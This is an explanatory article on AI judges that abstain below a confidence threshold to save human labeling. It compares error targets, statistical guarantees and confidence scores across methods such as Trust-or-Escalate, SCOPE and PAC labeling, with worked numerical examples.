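# Human labeling saved by AI judges that abstain at a fixed reliability target

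## AI judges, human labels and the option to abstain

An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a human evaluator. Developers use them to run benchmarks and leaderboards, and to produce preference labels for training other models. Their main attraction is that they cost less than human evaluators. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human evaluation the gold standard for measuring preferences but "exceptionally slow and costly". Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, start from the case of a million pairs of answers, more than anyone could realistically pay people to read.

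An AI judge can decide only the items it is confident about and leave the rest to people. How much human labor this saves depends on how many items the judge can decide while still agreeing with people as often as the user requires.

### Choosing between answers and grading one

AI judges do two kinds of task. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score. A correct/incorrect verdict is a score with only two values. In both tasks, the user can also show the judge a reference solution, which helps a good deal when the judge is easily misled. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten math questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

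Pairwise comparison requires many more verdicts as the number of models grows. Ten models make 45 pairs per question, and a hundred make 4,950. Grading needs only one verdict per answer, but a grade can miss a small difference between two good answers, and absolute scores tend to shift when the user changes the judge model. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise ranking is usually used to collect preferences, and single scores are used to grade against a rubric or give students feedback. The two formats can contradict each other, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats consistency between them as one measure of a judge's reliability.

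Most research on abstaining judges uses pairwise comparison, so an "item" is usually a question with two answers, and a verdict is usually A or B.

### Why human labels are the standard

Human labels are the only thing to check an AI judge against when the question is one of preference. If the question is which of two summaries readers prefer, the readers' choices are the answer, and a judge that disagrees with them is wrong by definition. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but in practice a person often still has to check it. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, is a typical case. An AI judge marked the agents' answers correct or incorrect, at least two people independently marked a sample of 300, and the judge matched the human label on 92.67% of them.

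That last figure is the judge-human agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. When several people labeled the same item, the human label is the one most of them chose.

People also often disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 expert-level labelers, mostly graduate students, to compare chatbot answers. Leaving ties aside, two labelers picked the same winner 81% of the time, and GPT-4 and a labeler did so 85% of the time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their labelers carefully and kept in close touch with them. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

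Agreement between people can be higher when they rate the accuracy of an answer. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801 between humans. Kappa corrects for chance agreement by subtracting it from observed agreement, then dividing by one minus chance agreement. On an evenly balanced yes/no question, a kappa of 0.8 would mean that two people agree 90% of the time.

Disagreement of this kind is mostly a matter of taste or attention, but difficulty is a more serious problem. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowd workers checking a proof or a piece of code under time pressure may favor whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. On such items, a judge could disagree with the human label because the judge is right. Human labels remain the standard for preferences for lack of a better one, but they limit what an agreement figure can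 show. If two experts disagree on one pair in five, a judge that differs from the human label on one pair in ten is not obviously wrong each time.

### Confidence, thresholds and coverage

An agreement rate of 85% means that 15 verdicts in 100 differ from the human label, but the user can't tell from the rate which 15. A confidence score is a number attached to each verdict to help identify them, by letting the user rank items from most to least trustworthy. The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to the verdict it chose. The user then sets a threshold, and the judge abstains, meaning it gives no verdict, on any item whose score is below it. Verdicts with scores at or above the threshold stand.

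Two quantities describe the outcome. Coverage is the share of items the judge decides without abstaining. Accepted-set error is the share of accepted verdicts that disagree with the human label. Write f(x) for the judge's verdict on item x, c(x) for its confidence score, y for the human label and λ for the threshold. Then:

- coverage = P( c(x) ≥ λ )
- accepted-set error = P( f(x) ≠ y, given that c(x) ≥ λ )

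The second is a share of the accepted items only, so an item on which the judge abstained cannot count against it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge has compared ten pairs of answers and that people have labeled the same ten pairs.

| Rank | Confidence score | Does the verdict match the human label? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes |
| 2 | 0.97 | yes |
| 3 | 0.94 | yes |
| 4 | 0.91 | yes |
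| 5 | 0.88 | no |
| 6 | 0.84 | yes |
| 7 | 0.79 | yes |
| 8 | 0.70 | yes |
| 9 | 0.62 | no |
| 10 | 0.55 | no |

Three thresholds give three quite different results:

| Threshold | Accepted verdicts | Coverage | Wrong among the accepted | Accepted-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.70 | 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The bottom row shows unfiltered judging, where the user accepts every verdict. A user who can tolerate 15% error among the accepted verdicts would choose a threshold of 0.70 and leave two pairs for people to label. Reducing the error to 10% requires a threshold of 0.90, which leaves six pairs, three times as many. The increase is exaggerated because the example has only ten items, but a stricter error target usually does require more human labeling.

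The error on the fifth pair matters most, because the judge was fairly sure of that verdict. At a threshold of 0.85, the judge would accept five verdicts and get one wrong, a 20% error rate, which is higher than at 0.70. If the confidence score had ranked the three wrong verdicts last, the judge could have decided seven pairs without error. Its coverage at zero error would have risen from 40% to 70% with no change in its overall accuracy. Coverage therefore depends on both how often the judge is right and how well its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

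Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a confidence score only has to rank items coherently and need not be a true probability. If every score in the table and every threshold were halved, the same verdicts would pass. Some researchers score the judge's uncertainty instead of its confidence. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, accept a verdict when the uncertainty is low enough, and they call the accepted-set error the "false discovery rate".

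In the example, people had to label all ten pairs to find out which verdicts were wrong, so using the judge saved no labor. To avoid this, people first label a sample of items, called a calibration set, and the user chooses the threshold on that sample. The threshold then applies to new items that nobody has labeled. Jung and colleagues used calibration sets of 500 items in most of their experiments. This works only if the new items resemble the calibration items. The judge may also happen to do better on the sample than on new items, so the more careful methods build in a margin when they set the threshold.

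### Where the idea comes from

The option to abstain is much older than language models. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave a rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an item instead of classifying it, and a general relation between the system's error and rejection rates. The rule achieves the lowest error for a given rejection rate if the system has the true probability of every class for every item. Real systems lack these probabilities, so much of the later work relies on rougher measures of confidence.

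*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys that work and separates two reasons for a model to abstain. An item may be ambiguous, so that the model cannot determine the right label from its input, or it may be novel, too unlike the training data for the model's guess to be reliable. Both reasons plausibly apply to AI judges, which are given pairs of answers so close that people disagree over them, and also questions from fields they handle badly. The survey also mentions that human experts need to step in on only a small number of cases, which is the benefit that matters most for labeling budgets.

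Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks under the name selective classification. Earlier work on neural networks had asked the user to assign one penalty to mistakes and another to abstentions. Geifman and El-Yaniv thought these penalties were hard to quantify in many applications, such as an autopilot that can hand the car back to its driver, so they let the user set an error rate instead. Their method looks for the highest coverage that stays within that rate. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, a network could classify almost 60% of the images with a guaranteed error of 2%, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's top five guesses.

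Jung and colleagues applied this to AI judges in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The main change is that an error now means disagreeing with the majority human label. A photograph of a cat has a true label that doesn't depend on a vote, but a preference between two chatbot answers does not. The guarantee is therefore about agreement with people.

### What happens to an abstained item

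The user has three options for an item on which the judge abstained, and only one of them has a direct human cost.

The first is to escalate the item to a human labeler. If the judge covers 80% of 10,000 items, people label the other 2,000 as well as the calibration set.

Another is to let a stronger model try. Jung and colleagues arranged three judges in a row, starting with the small open model Mistral-7B, going on to GPT-3.5 and ending with GPT-4, each with its own threshold. An item moves along the row until some judge is confident enough, and it stays undecided only if all three abstain. This costs computing money and no human time. (Jung and colleagues call this step escalation as well; here the word always refers to people.)

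The user can also drop the item for free, but the remaining items are then no longer a fair sample. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels per item on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on chatbot answers. On average, 90.2% of labelers sided with the majority on items the judges decided, compared with 81.5% on items where the judges abstained. A leaderboard that leaves out these more contestable items therefore rests on easier comparisons than its users probably assume. The lower agreement is also a slight problem for escalation, because one person's label on an abstained item is less likely to match the next person's.

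### The test sets

Seven sets of items recur in the measurements of coverage.

- TL;DR consists of Reddit posts with pairs of short summaries, for which Stiennon and colleagues published 64,832 human comparisons.
- Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote on the answers; Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted more than 240,000 votes and found them in good agreement with expert raters.
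- Auto-J is a small curated benchmark for testing AI judges, with one human label per item and "tie" among the possible labels.
- MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to math, with about 3,000 expert votes on the answers of six models.
- RewardBench, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt, with human verification, in 2,985 core items on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.
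- JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong answer from the same model.
- *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) is a collection of human preferences that records helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

The labels in these sets do not all mean the same thing. JudgeBench takes its labels from answer keys and automatic checks, so a judge's score there measures correctness and is only loosely a measure of judge-human agreement. Many RewardBench pairs also differ in something checkable, such as a bug in the code. RewardBench has become rather easy, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a successor, *RewardBench 2*, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. Chatbot Arena votes record only preferences, which can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people who evaluate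 language models have raised their standards over time. If so, a calibration set from a few years ago may contain labels that people would no longer give.

Badshah and colleagues leave out tied items, following Jung and colleagues, whose TL;DR and Chatbot Arena data also had no tie label. This reduces the task to a choice between A and B, but it also makes the judge look better. In the MT-Bench data of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human labelers on 66% of 1,343 votes when ties counted. Excluding ties and verdicts that flipped when the two answers swapped places left 859 votes, with 85% agreement. Agreement between humans also rose, from 63% to 81%. Real evaluation batches contain many near-ties, so coverage measured on tie-free data is probably somewhat too high.

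## What the reliability target applies to

A target of "at most 10% error" can mean that at most 10% of the judge's accepted verdicts are wrong, or that at most 10% of all labels in the finished dataset are wrong. The dataset-wide version is easier to meet because the finished dataset also contains human labels, which usually count as correct. Some published savings figures use the first version and others use the second. Work on automated grading often uses agreement statistics instead, which are not error rates.

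### Error among the accepted verdicts

Jung and colleagues require the threshold to keep accepted-set error at or below a level α that the user picks. With α = 0.1, the judge must match the human label on at least 90% of the items it decides. Badshah and colleagues limit the same kind of error, but write it as the expected number of wrong accepted verdicts divided by the expected number of accepted verdicts.

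Neither version uses human labels on escalated items, so accepted-set error is the natural target for anyone who uses only the judge's verdicts, for example in a leaderboard that drops abstained items. The target sets no minimum coverage, so a judge that decides one item in a hundred can meet it.

### Error in the finished dataset

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, set their target on the whole dataset. Take n items with expert labels Y₁ to Yₙ, most of which nobody has collected yet. Let Ỹᵢ be the label that item i ends up with, whether it comes from the AI or from an expert. The labels are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if

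- (1/n) Σ ℓ(Yᵢ, Ỹᵢ) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − α

Here ℓ is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match, so the left side is the error over the whole dataset. For numerical scores, ℓ can be the squared difference instead. Expert-labeled items add nothing to the sum because the expert's label is correct by definition.

The symbol α means different things in different papers. In PAC labeling, ε is the error level and α is the chance of exceeding it. Jung and colleagues use α for the error level and δ for the chance of exceeding it.

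*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also limits whole-dataset error, in a system that sends each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person. It limits the expected error on new items from the same source, while PAC labeling limits the actual error in one dataset. The paper reports savings as a reduction in annotation cost, including the cost of running the models, so its figures don't measure coverage.

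### Converting one target into the other

Suppose the judge's coverage is C and its accepted-set error is A. Out of n items, the judge decides C × n and gets A × C × n of them wrong. If people label the rest without error, those are the only wrong labels in the dataset. Dividing by n gives

- whole-dataset error = coverage × accepted-set error

A judge with 60% coverage that gets 10% of its accepted verdicts wrong therefore produces a dataset with 6% error. At the same coverage, a 10% error target for the whole dataset would allow nearly 17% of the accepted verdicts to be wrong.

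The table shows how this affects coverage, using invented numbers for 1,000 items ranked from most to least confident and accepted in blocks of 100.

| Verdicts accepted | Wrong in the latest 100 | Wrong so far | Accepted-set error | Whole-dataset error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 6 | 9 | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 300 | 9 | 18 | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 12 | 30 | 7.5% | 3.0% |
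| 500 | 14 | 44 | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| 600 | 16 | 60 | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| 700 | 18 | 78 | 11.1% | 7.8% |
| 800 | 22 | 100 | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 900 | 30 | 130 | 14.4% | 13.0% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 170 | 17.0% | 17.0% |

Under a 10% accepted-set target, the judge decides 600 items and people label 400. Under a 10% whole-dataset target, the same judge with the same scores decides 800 and people label 200. The gap is wider with 5% targets, where the judge decides 20% of items under the accepted-set target and 50% under the whole-dataset target.

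Under a whole-dataset target, a judge can save much of the human labeling even if its confidence scores are useless. Suppose this judge's scores were random, so that 17% of its verdicts were wrong at every threshold. It could never meet a 10% accepted-set target, but it could meet a 10% whole-dataset target at 59% coverage (0.10 / 0.17) because people would label the other 41%. A large saving under a whole-dataset target is therefore weak evidence that the judge's confidence scores separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

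*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares PAC labeling with its own method, which limits accepted-set error. In one test, CLIP, a model that matches images to text, labeled ImageNet photographs and got about 40% wrong. With both targets at 10%, accepted-set error was 9.9% under the paper's method and 18.5% under PAC labeling. The paper's method accepted 46% of CLIP's correct labels, a share the paper calls "power", and PAC labeling accepted 68%. Given CLIP's overall error, coverage works out to about 30% for the paper's method and 50% for PAC labeling. The gap was much smaller for a more accurate model, Qwen3-32B, on the multiple-choice exam questions of MMLU, where coverage works out to about 72% and 78%. Neither task involves preferences, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI judge.

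### Agreement statistics in grading

Researchers who study automated grading often use quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered grades:

- kappa = 1 − (Σ w O) / (Σ w E), with w = (g − h)²

The sums run over every pair of a model grade g and a human grade h. O is the number of answers that received that pair of grades, and E is the number expected by chance. *Get It Scored Using AutoSAS* (2020) describes how to calculate E by multiplying the two graders' histograms of scores. A miss by two grades counts four times as much as a miss by one.

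Kappa has no fixed conversion to an error rate because E depends on how the grades are spread. On questions split evenly between right and wrong answers, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. If a judge and a teacher agree just as often but both mark 90% of the answers right, chance would produce only 18% disagreement, and kappa falls to 1 − 0.10/0.18, or 0.44. Abstention can also change the spread. If a judge is confident mostly about full-mark answers, its accepted grades could have a low kappa but few mistakes.

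In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) measure kappa on the accepted grades and treat 0.80 as expert level. They give no statistical guarantee that grades for new answers will reach that level. In their experiments, they chose the threshold that gave the highest kappa on calibration data while keeping coverage in a practical range, typically 35–65%. Because this range partly determined coverage, their figures don't show the largest share of answers the model could have graded at a kappa of 0.80.

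### A target met on average or for one calibration set

If the calibration set happens to contain too few of the judge's confident mistakes, the threshold will be too lenient. A user who calibrates once can't tell whether this has happened, so it matters how a guarantee accounts for unlucky calibration sets.

Jung and colleagues guarantee that the target holds with probability at least 1 − δ over random draws of the calibration set. They set δ to 0.1, so at least nine in ten calibration sets should give a threshold that meets the target. In 1,000 random splits of the TL;DR data, 90.8% of runs reached the 90% agreement target. HyPAC's guarantee has the same form.

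Candès and colleagues set the probability at 95% in their experiments. They treat the dataset as fixed, so the only randomness comes from the labeling procedure, mainly the random choice of items for experts to label first. Their guarantee therefore applies to the user's own dataset and needs no assumption about where its items came from. With a guarantee about new items, the error rate in a given batch can still differ from the true rate. If the true rate is 10% and the judge accepts 200 verdicts, the rate in that batch will typically be off by about two percentage points.

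Badshah and colleagues guarantee the target only on average over calibration sets and test items. They tested Skywork-Critic, a model trained to compare answers, on MT-Bench with a 10% error target. The average error over 1,000 splits was 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a single run with 12% error would not be unusual.

Huang and colleagues, whose guarantee is also an average, measured how often single runs miss. These are their results for Qwen3-32B on MMLU with a 10% target:

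| Calibration items | Runs with error above 10% | Error that one run in ten exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 45% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 46% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 11.4% |

A larger calibration set did not make a miss less likely, but it made the misses much smaller. After a single calibration under an average guarantee, there are close to even odds that the error rate will exceed the target, usually by a small amount if the calibration set is large. This is probably fine for a company that recalibrates for every new batch, since high and low errors roughly cancel out. For a benchmark that is labeled once and published, the high-probability guarantee seems clearly better, although its safety margin usually reduces coverage somewhat.

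"On average" also has two meanings. Suppose one run accepts 10 verdicts and gets 5 wrong, while another accepts 990 and gets 45 wrong. Pooling the verdicts, as in the formula of Badshah and colleagues, gives an error rate of 5%. Averaging the two runs' error rates, as Huang and colleagues do, gives 27%. The two figures are close when every run accepts a similar number of verdicts, but can be far apart when coverage is low and varies between runs.

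### What the guarantees leave open

All of these guarantees apply to items as a whole, so the error rate in a subgroup can be much higher. If a judge accepts 900 chat comparisons with 7% error and 100 math comparisons with 37% error, its overall error on accepted items is exactly 10%. A leaderboard built on those verdicts could badly misrank models that are strong in math. Huang and colleagues found a mild real example on MMLU, where the overall error met the target but the error on machine-learning questions exceeded it. Calibrating each subject separately fixed this, though every subject then needs its own human-labeled sample.

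A threshold can also fail when the new items differ from the calibration items. Badshah and colleagues calibrated thresholds for 10% error on RewardBench, then applied them to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are harder for these judges. The error on those two benchmarks was 15% to 20%.

The conversion between targets has a weakness of its own, because it assumes that people label escalated items perfectly. If they get a share H of those items wrong, the formula becomes

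- whole-dataset error = C × A + (1 − C) × H

H may well be large. On the Chatbot Arena items where the judge abstained in Jung and colleagues' study, only 81.5% of labelers agreed with the majority. If one person labels each escalated item and the majority label is the standard, H is about 18.5%. It is probably somewhat higher, because each labeler's own vote helped to form the majority. With 60% coverage and 10% accepted-set error, judge errors then affect 6% of the whole dataset and human errors affect 7.4%. The total error is 13.4%, more than double the 6% from the simple formula. PAC labeling and HyPAC avoid this problem only by treating the human label as the truth.

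Mistakes in the calibration labels can instead lower coverage. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, the coverage of Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 15%, but the error on accepted verdicts, measured against clean labels, stayed below the target. The flipped labels made correct verdicts look wrong, so the method set a much stricter threshold than necessary.

### Comparing two reported savings

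| Work | What the target limits | How firmly it holds | How the work reports savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Accepted-set error | For at least 90% of calibration sets | Coverage |
| Badshah and colleagues | Accepted-set error | On average | Coverage |
| Huang and colleagues | Accepted-set error | On average | Power and coverage |
| Candès and colleagues | Whole-dataset error | With 95% probability for the dataset in hand | Share of items without an expert label |
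| Zeng and colleagues | Whole-dataset error on new items | With a probability the user sets | Reduction in annotation cost |
| Raikote and colleagues | Kappa on accepted grades | No guarantee | Coverage, typically within a preset range |

To compare two savings, a reader needs the error level, the set of items it applies to and the coverage. Suppose one project reports 60% coverage at 10% accepted-set error, and another reports 60% coverage at 5% whole-dataset error. Dividing 5% by 60% gives an accepted-set error of 8.3%, so the second project did slightly better. The reader also needs the judge's error with no abstention, because a judge that is wrong on 11% of items barely needs to abstain to meet a 10% target of either kind.

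Readers also need to know who labeled the escalated items and whether the saving already subtracts the calibration labels. Candès and colleagues subtract them, but coverage figures usually don't, and the difference can be large for a small dataset. If people label 500 of 2,500 items for calibration and the judge then decides 60% of the other 2,000, it saves 1,200 labels, or 48% of the total.

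## How the threshold is set and why methods differ in coverage

The simplest way to set a threshold for 10% error is to choose the lowest one with an error rate under 10% on the calibration set, but the error rate on new items is then about as likely to be above 10% as below it. Methods with a guarantee therefore set a stricter limit on calibration errors, which reduces coverage somewhat. In the published comparisons, though, coverage often depends more on how well the confidence score ranks items.

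### Fixed-sequence testing

Jung and colleagues begin at a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and lower it step by step. At each threshold, they:

- count the calibration items that the judge would accept (n) and the wrong verdicts among them (k)
- work out the highest error rate that is still plausible given those two counts
- continue to the next threshold if that rate is no higher than the target, and otherwise stop and use the last threshold that passed

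The highest plausible error rate is an exact binomial upper bound, also known as a Clopper-Pearson bound:

- upper bound = the largest R for which P( Bin(n, R) ≤ k ) ≥ δ

Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n verdicts when each verdict is wrong with probability R. If δ is 0.1, an error rate above the bound would produce k or fewer errors less than 10% of the time.

Suppose the judge accepts 100 calibration items and the target is 10% error. If the true error rate were 10%, there would be a 5.8% chance of seeing five or fewer errors and an 11.7% chance of seeing six or fewer. The threshold therefore passes with at most five errors, because six are not good enough evidence that the true rate is below 10%.

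Testing many thresholds creates many chances to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv dealt with this by splitting δ across all the thresholds, which makes each test much stricter. Testing in a fixed order avoids the split, because the procedure can end on a too-lenient threshold only if the first too-lenient one it tests passes, which happens at most 10% of the time.

The drawback is that a few high-confidence mistakes can end the procedure early. Suppose the starting threshold admits 30 calibration items with two errors. That is too little evidence that the error rate is below 10%, so the test fails at once and the judge abstains on everything, even if its next 300 verdicts are all correct. Even with no errors, the threshold must accept at least 22 items to pass.

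Using several judges in sequence requires a wider margin. Jung and colleagues divide δ equally among the judges and calibrate each one on the items that the earlier judges left undecided. With three judges, each gets a δ of about 0.033, which lowers the number of errors allowed in 100 accepted items from five to four.

### SCOPE's condition

SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, replaces the binomial bound with a simple count. A threshold qualifies if

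- calibration errors ≤ α × accepted calibration items − 1

With 100 accepted items and a 10% error target (α = 0.1), the judge can make at most nine errors. Each correct verdict adds α to a running total, each wrong verdict subtracts 1 − α, and the final total must be at least 1. This margin allows for the next item, which is unlabeled and which the judge may get wrong.

SCOPE uses the most lenient threshold that qualifies, even if stricter ones fail. In the example with two early mistakes, it would use the threshold that admits all 330 items, where the limit is 32 errors.

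The table shows how many errors each method allows at a single threshold, with a 10% target and δ = 0.1 for the binomial test.

| Accepted calibration items | Most errors, binomial test | Most errors, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | cannot pass | 0 |
| 22 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 9 |
| 200 | 14 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 99 |

The limits differ because the methods offer different guarantees. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, a set of 100 verdicts has nine or fewer errors 45% of the time. A threshold that is slightly too lenient will therefore meet SCOPE's condition in almost half of all calibration sets. This is acceptable if the error only has to meet the target on average, but not if the guarantee must hold for 90% of calibration sets. The gap between the limits narrows with more data. At 1,000 accepted items, the binomial test allows 8.7% error and SCOPE allows 9.9%.

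The proof of SCOPE's guarantee is also flawed because it treats a new item as interchangeable with the calibration items, even though the method fits the threshold to the calibration items alone. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time and its confidence scores are random. Its true error rate is then 12% at every threshold. But in about 28% of calibration sets, the ten most confident verdicts are all correct by chance, which satisfies the condition. Whenever SCOPE accepts this judge's verdicts, 12% of them are wrong on average, which exceeds the guaranteed limit of 10%.

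This probably matters little when the score ranks verdicts reasonably well. In the main experiments of Badshah and colleagues, average error at a 10% target was 9.7% to 9.9%. The risky case is a judge with a poor confidence score and an overall error rate slightly above the target. The binomial test handles that case correctly, because the first threshold with 12% true error passes in fewer than 10% of calibration sets.

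### What the margin cost on TL;DR

On TL;DR, Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement and used 500 calibration items in each of 1,000 random splits. Their sequence of three judges decided 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of runs. For comparison, they used the strongest judge, GPT-4, alone and chose the lowest threshold that kept error on the calibration items below 10%, without a statistical margin. GPT-4 decided 57.7% of items but met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

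The setup with the margin has two points less coverage and nearly double the success rate. The margin itself probably lowers coverage by more than two points, because the two setups differ in other ways. One has three judges, and the weaker two made more than half of its decisions.

The setups probably also used different confidence scores. Mistral-7B covered 5.6% of items when used alone with no margin, but decided about 16% under a stricter test as the first of the three judges. A stricter test can't raise coverage if the score stays the same, so the score was probably better in the three-judge setup. Applying both rules to the same judge with the same score would show how much the margin alone reduces coverage.

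### Why ranking matters as much as accuracy

Two hypothetical judges each compared 1,000 pairs and got 200 wrong. The table lists each judge's verdicts from most to least confident, in blocks of 200.

| Verdicts accepted | Judge A: wrong in the latest 200 | Judge A: accepted-set error | Judge B: wrong in the latest 200 | Judge B: accepted-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 12 | 6.0% |
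| 400 | 10 | 3.5% | 34 | 11.5% |
| 600 | 26 | 6.7% | 45 | 15.2% |
| 800 | 60 | 12.5% | 50 | 17.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20.0% | 59 | 20.0% |

If the threshold can fall only at the end of a block, both the binomial test and SCOPE's condition give judge A 60% coverage and judge B 20% at a 10% error target. People therefore have to label twice as many items for judge B, even though both judges are 80% accurate. Most of judge A's mistakes are among its least confident verdicts, which the threshold removes, while judge B's mistakes are spread more evenly.

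Researchers usually measure ranking quality with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random confidence scores give 0.5. Judge A's AUROC is about 0.80 and judge B's is about 0.64, which is a realistic gap for AI judges.

Badshah and colleagues' MT-Bench results show the effect with real judges. Qwen2.5-32B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-14B (78.4% against 76.6%) but had a lower AUROC (0.729 against 0.777). The two models' coverage at 10% error was almost identical, at 50.2% and 50.4%. The smaller model's lower confidence in its extra mistakes apparently made up for them.

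AUROC is only a rough guide to coverage. Llama-3.1-70B was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-14B and had a lower AUROC (0.744), but it covered more, at 54.3%. AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, while coverage depends on where in the ranking the accumulated error crosses the target. Poor ranking among a judge's doubtful verdicts can lower AUROC without reducing coverage if those verdicts all fall below the threshold.

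A better score can more than make up for the coverage lost by adding a margin. Badshah and colleagues also tuned a threshold for Qwen2.5-7B with no margin, using the plain probability of the chosen verdict as the score. This gave 10.2% coverage and 11.6% error, above the 10% target. With a better score and SCOPE's margin, coverage rose to 24.6% and error fell to 9.7%.

### Two ways to improve the score

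The plain probability is a poor score partly because AI judges tend to be overconfident about preferences. Jung and colleagues address this with simulated annotators. They prompt the judge five times, each time with five example choices from a different human labeler, and average the resulting probabilities. The confidence score is the average for the favored answer, so it drops when the simulated annotators disagree.

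Simulated annotators raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723 on AlpacaEval, a set of instruction-following tasks. Part of this gain may depend little on human preferences, since AUROC was still 0.705 when the researchers replaced the labels in the examples with random ones. On TL;DR, random labels barely helped (0.734, compared with 0.731 for the plain probability and 0.755 for simulated annotators), so the real preferences seemed to matter there.

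Adding simulated annotators raises coverage only modestly. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement, going from one simulated annotator to five raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% and more than quadrupled the cost of API calls. More elaborate methods don't necessarily do better. For Mistral-7B, Jung and colleagues sampled 20 written explanations per item and measured how much their meanings varied. On AlpacaEval, this gave an AUROC of 0.572, compared with 0.632 for simulated annotators.

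Bidirectional preference entropy, the score that Badshah and colleagues use, needs only two calls per item. It targets position bias, the tendency of a judge to favor whichever answer comes first (or second). The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities that it gives to answer A. With p as the average, the uncertainty score is

- s = −[ p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ]

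If the judge gives answer A a 95% probability in both orders, s is about 0.20. If it gives 95% to whichever answer comes first, the probabilities for A are 95% and 5%, p is 50%, and s reaches its maximum of about 0.69. With only one order, the judge would have appeared 95% confident in both cases. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

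Averaging the judge's probabilities also works better than the older approach of showing it the answers in both orders and recording only whether the two verdicts agree. Badshah and colleagues gave both approaches the same final verdicts, so their accuracy was identical. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, AUROC was 0.679 with agreement alone and 0.777 with the averaged probabilities.

### Trust-or-Escalate against SCOPE

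Badshah and colleagues compared SCOPE with the method of Jung and colleagues, which they call Trust-or-Escalate, on MT-Bench. Both methods had a 10% error target, and each judge worked alone.

| Judge | Coverage, Trust-or-Escalate | Coverage, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.1% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.1% | 54.3% |

The comparison changes both the confidence score and the statistical test, so it can't show how much each contributes to the difference in coverage. The score probably accounts for a large part. This version of Trust-or-Escalate used simulated annotators but counted their votes instead of averaging their probabilities. With five votes and two possible answers, the majority share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%.

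A three-valued score leaves almost no choice of threshold. The user can accept either the unanimous verdicts alone or those plus every four-to-one verdict. If adding the four-to-one verdicts raises the error bound above the target, the user can accept only the unanimous ones. Badshah and colleagues give this as the reason for the low coverage. The original method averages probabilities, which allows many more thresholds, so the table probably understates the coverage it can reach.

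The stricter binomial test must also account for some of the gap. With around 500 accepted calibration items, it allows about 8% error, while SCOPE allows 9.8%. That difference could reduce coverage a fair amount on MT-Bench, where coverage falls quickly as the target gets stricter. A user who needs the high-probability guarantee can therefore expect less coverage than SCOPE reports, but probably not as little as 17%.

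*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that recovers coverage under the strict test by sending uncertain items to a second evaluation mode before it abstains. The system has two thresholds, and the exact binomial guarantee holds for both together. Its coverage was higher than with a single mode.

### A more accurate judge with a useless score

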